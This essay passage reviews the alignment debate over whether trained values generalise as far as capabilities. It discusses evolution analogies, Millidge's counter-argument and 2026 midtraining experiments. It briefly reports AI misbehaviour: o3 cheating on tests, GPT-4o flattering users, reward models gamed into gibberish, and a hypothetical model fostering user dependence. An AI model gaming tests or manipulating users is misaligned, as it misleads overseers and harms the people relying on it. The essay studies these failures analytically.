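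Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well" because many kinds of training push a system towards the same general methods. He argues that the goals the system uses those methods for can vary freely, and that nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers chose. Bensinger asserted the same asymmetry against Kruel in 2013, but Soares gives the fullest defence of it.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds that capable systems repair their own skills. Suppose flawed training data teaches a model that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with 2. Eventually the model's design for a bridge fails a simulation, and the model traces the fault and stops trusting its hunch. Now suppose the data taught it to be nice but also, when possible, to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model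 may notice this desire, but it can judge it only by what it already wants. The essay describes the same contrast in people. Adrenaline once helped people survive tigers but now hurts their performance in mathematics exams, and students try to calm down because they want to pass. Condoms have separated sex from reproduction, but few people try to correct their desire for sex as a result.

The essay also argues that even a training run with a design error tends to teach a model some general skill, because that skill is useful for so many tasks, whereas good values need precise training. If developers meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be worse at weather tasks than they hoped, but it would still know more than before.

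Qwen's improvement with random rewards fits this, but the models that learned to write "python" or nothing at all are evidence against it. A faulty reward is unlikely to teach a model a new skill if the model can earn the reward without any skill.

The claim that nothing corrects wrong aims also needs a qualification. Developers are part of an AI system's environment, and they correct aims they can see and dislike, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Natural selection also still acts on people. Those who want children more will tend to have more of them, so that desire should spread if it is partly heritable. But the contraceptive pill has been on sale for only two or three generations, which has given selection little time to respond to it. Both kinds of correction may be too slow or miss too much.

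### Does human evolution resemble AI training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case had causes that AI training does not share. Natural selection acts once per generation, by slightly changing which genes are common. Meanwhile each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, that is

2 × 20 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.26 billion updates

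for every single step of selection. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Human culture began to save some of it. Even if only one ten-thousandth survived, information would build up about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI developers have no similar reserve of wasted learning to release.

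Pope's separate objection about goals is that ancient and modern people are the results of two different training runs, so it's no surprise that they behave differently. Each modern person started as a baby and learned in modern surroundings, from modern rewards. The usual story instead treats humans as a system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

This is a strong objection to calling contraception goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, but it weakens the broader point less. The rewards that people learn from, such as pleasure and pain, led to different behaviour once the surroundings changed, whatever process set up those rewards.

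Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, develops that answer in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and tells a story instead. A demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning ability and innate drives, checks that they behave well in the Africa of the time, and leaves.

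| In the human case | Soares and Yudkowsky compare it to | Byrnes compares it to |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, or Ev | The training process | Developers who write the training code and rewards |
| One person's lifetime of learning | What the AI does after training | The AI's training |
| A modern adult | The AI in unfamiliar conditions | The trained AI, still learning |

When Ev returns today, people still like sweet food, novelty and company, so every drive works as designed. But they also eat ice cream, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them. People created these options by inventing ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them, so Ev's tests could not have included them. Byrnes expects that an AI that can build on its own ideas in this way would surprise its developers for the same reason.

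Pope's objection about separate training runs no longer applies, because the story compares a person's learning with an AI's training. The story also turns the human case into a true design error, made by someone with an intention. But it is a thought experiment, and Ev's mistakes are invented to fit the story. Byrnes concedes that whether Ev would be upset depends on unspecified details of Ev's purpose.

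Judged by reproductive fitness, humans may have done fairly well. The population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion. Byrnes credits Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace with the argument that people have not really abandoned the goal of reproducing, because most still want children and humanity is in no danger of dying out for lack of them. But birth rates in most countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that would keep the population steady, and Byrnes adds that if people cared about fitness itself, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Human aims have drifted from fitness without ruining it so far, so a system pursuing the wrong goal can still produce much of the intended result for a long time.

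Ev also left for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch a system as it works, inspect its internal activity and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that this could make a large difference but doubts that people will keep up with systems that constantly produce new ideas.

A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* challenged Pope's explanation of human progress, arguing that many animals teach their young and should also have built civilisations if passing on knowledge were enough. Pope replied that animals already pass on as much as they can. A lion cub that learns to hunt from its mother gets a fixed advantage, and the next generation gets the same one, whereas human culture keeps growing. That seems a reasonable answer, though it doesn't explain why only humans developed a culture that keeps growing.

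Pope had written that once the mechanism behind human history is understood and does not apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard of evidence would rule out most arguments from past cases. The counter-argument in the discussion of that response was that the causes behind a programmer's choices are so unlike those behind evolution's "choices" that neither is informative about the other.

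Mowshowitz is right that an example can illustrate a mechanism even when its details differ, but it doesn't show how often that mechanism occurs. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the pessimist defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but it also means we have only one case to generalize from.

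Yudkowsky and Soares revived the argument in 2025 by making evolution central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that their thesis rests on analogies, such as the difficulty of predicting ice cream or the peacock's tail, rather than evidence. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposed a different comparison. Breeders look at the trait they want, such as tameness, and choose which animals reproduce, much as developers choose which behaviour to reward. Dogs are a fairly encouraging example, because most of them like people. But breeders who selected for flat faces produced pugs that struggle to breathe, so selecting carefully for one trait can still damage a capability that nobody was checking.

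### Might values generalize further than skill?

Beren Millidge argued for the opposite asymmetry in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models can be small additions to the language models whose answers they score. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss their values constantly. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and leave it alone, but has no such safe default when it doesn't know how to build a bridge.

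Byrnes illustrates Millidge's idea by noting that a person who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. If an AI learns preferences of this kind, they could cover actions well beyond its present abilities.

But Millidge's evidence is mostly about a system's judgement, while Soares's prediction is about what it will do. Soares had already said that good answers to moral questions would not be reassuring. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think a cleverer chimpanzee would stop eating out of hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. OpenAI's o3 showed the same gap between judging and acting when it cheated on tests.

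Millidge also acknowledges that a reward model can fail if training optimizes hard against it without restraint, as happened with the GPT-2 copies that wrote cheerful gibberish. So the ability to judge may generalize further than skill in ordinary situations but still fail when a skilled system is searching for errors in the judgments.

Soares's position also has a weakness, the admitted "inconvenient property" that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the evidence that could warn them is already available. If good behaviour in today's models is no evidence against the theory, those models can't provide much evidence for it either.

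A commenter on Byrnes's review suggested that AI might do better than animals because developers can train a model on concepts, using millions of examples of what people approve of and why. Genes can hold too little information for this, so they have to define rewards by simple sensory features, such as sweetness. The beetle and the turtle are consistent with this, since shininess and brightness are very simple cues. A beetle with a concept of "female of my species" would presumably ignore the bottle. But people have such concepts and still use contraception, because understanding what a desire evolved for does not change the desire.

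Experiments in 2026 have begun to measure how far trained values generalise. They use midtraining, a stage between general training on text and the final training in how to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules a model should follow. After identical later training in good behaviour, two models could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents had described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by models acting as agents.

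OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less hopeful result. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI changed a model's behaviour on tests that resembled those documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent tasks, the model scored about the same whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

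Together these results suggest that how far values generalize depends heavily on the training method. One would not expect this from either Soares's attractor well or Millidge's list of reasons. To settle whether skill or values generalize further, researchers would have to track both in the same models, on tasks that differ gradually more from the training. They would also need to score what the models judge to be right separately from what they do.
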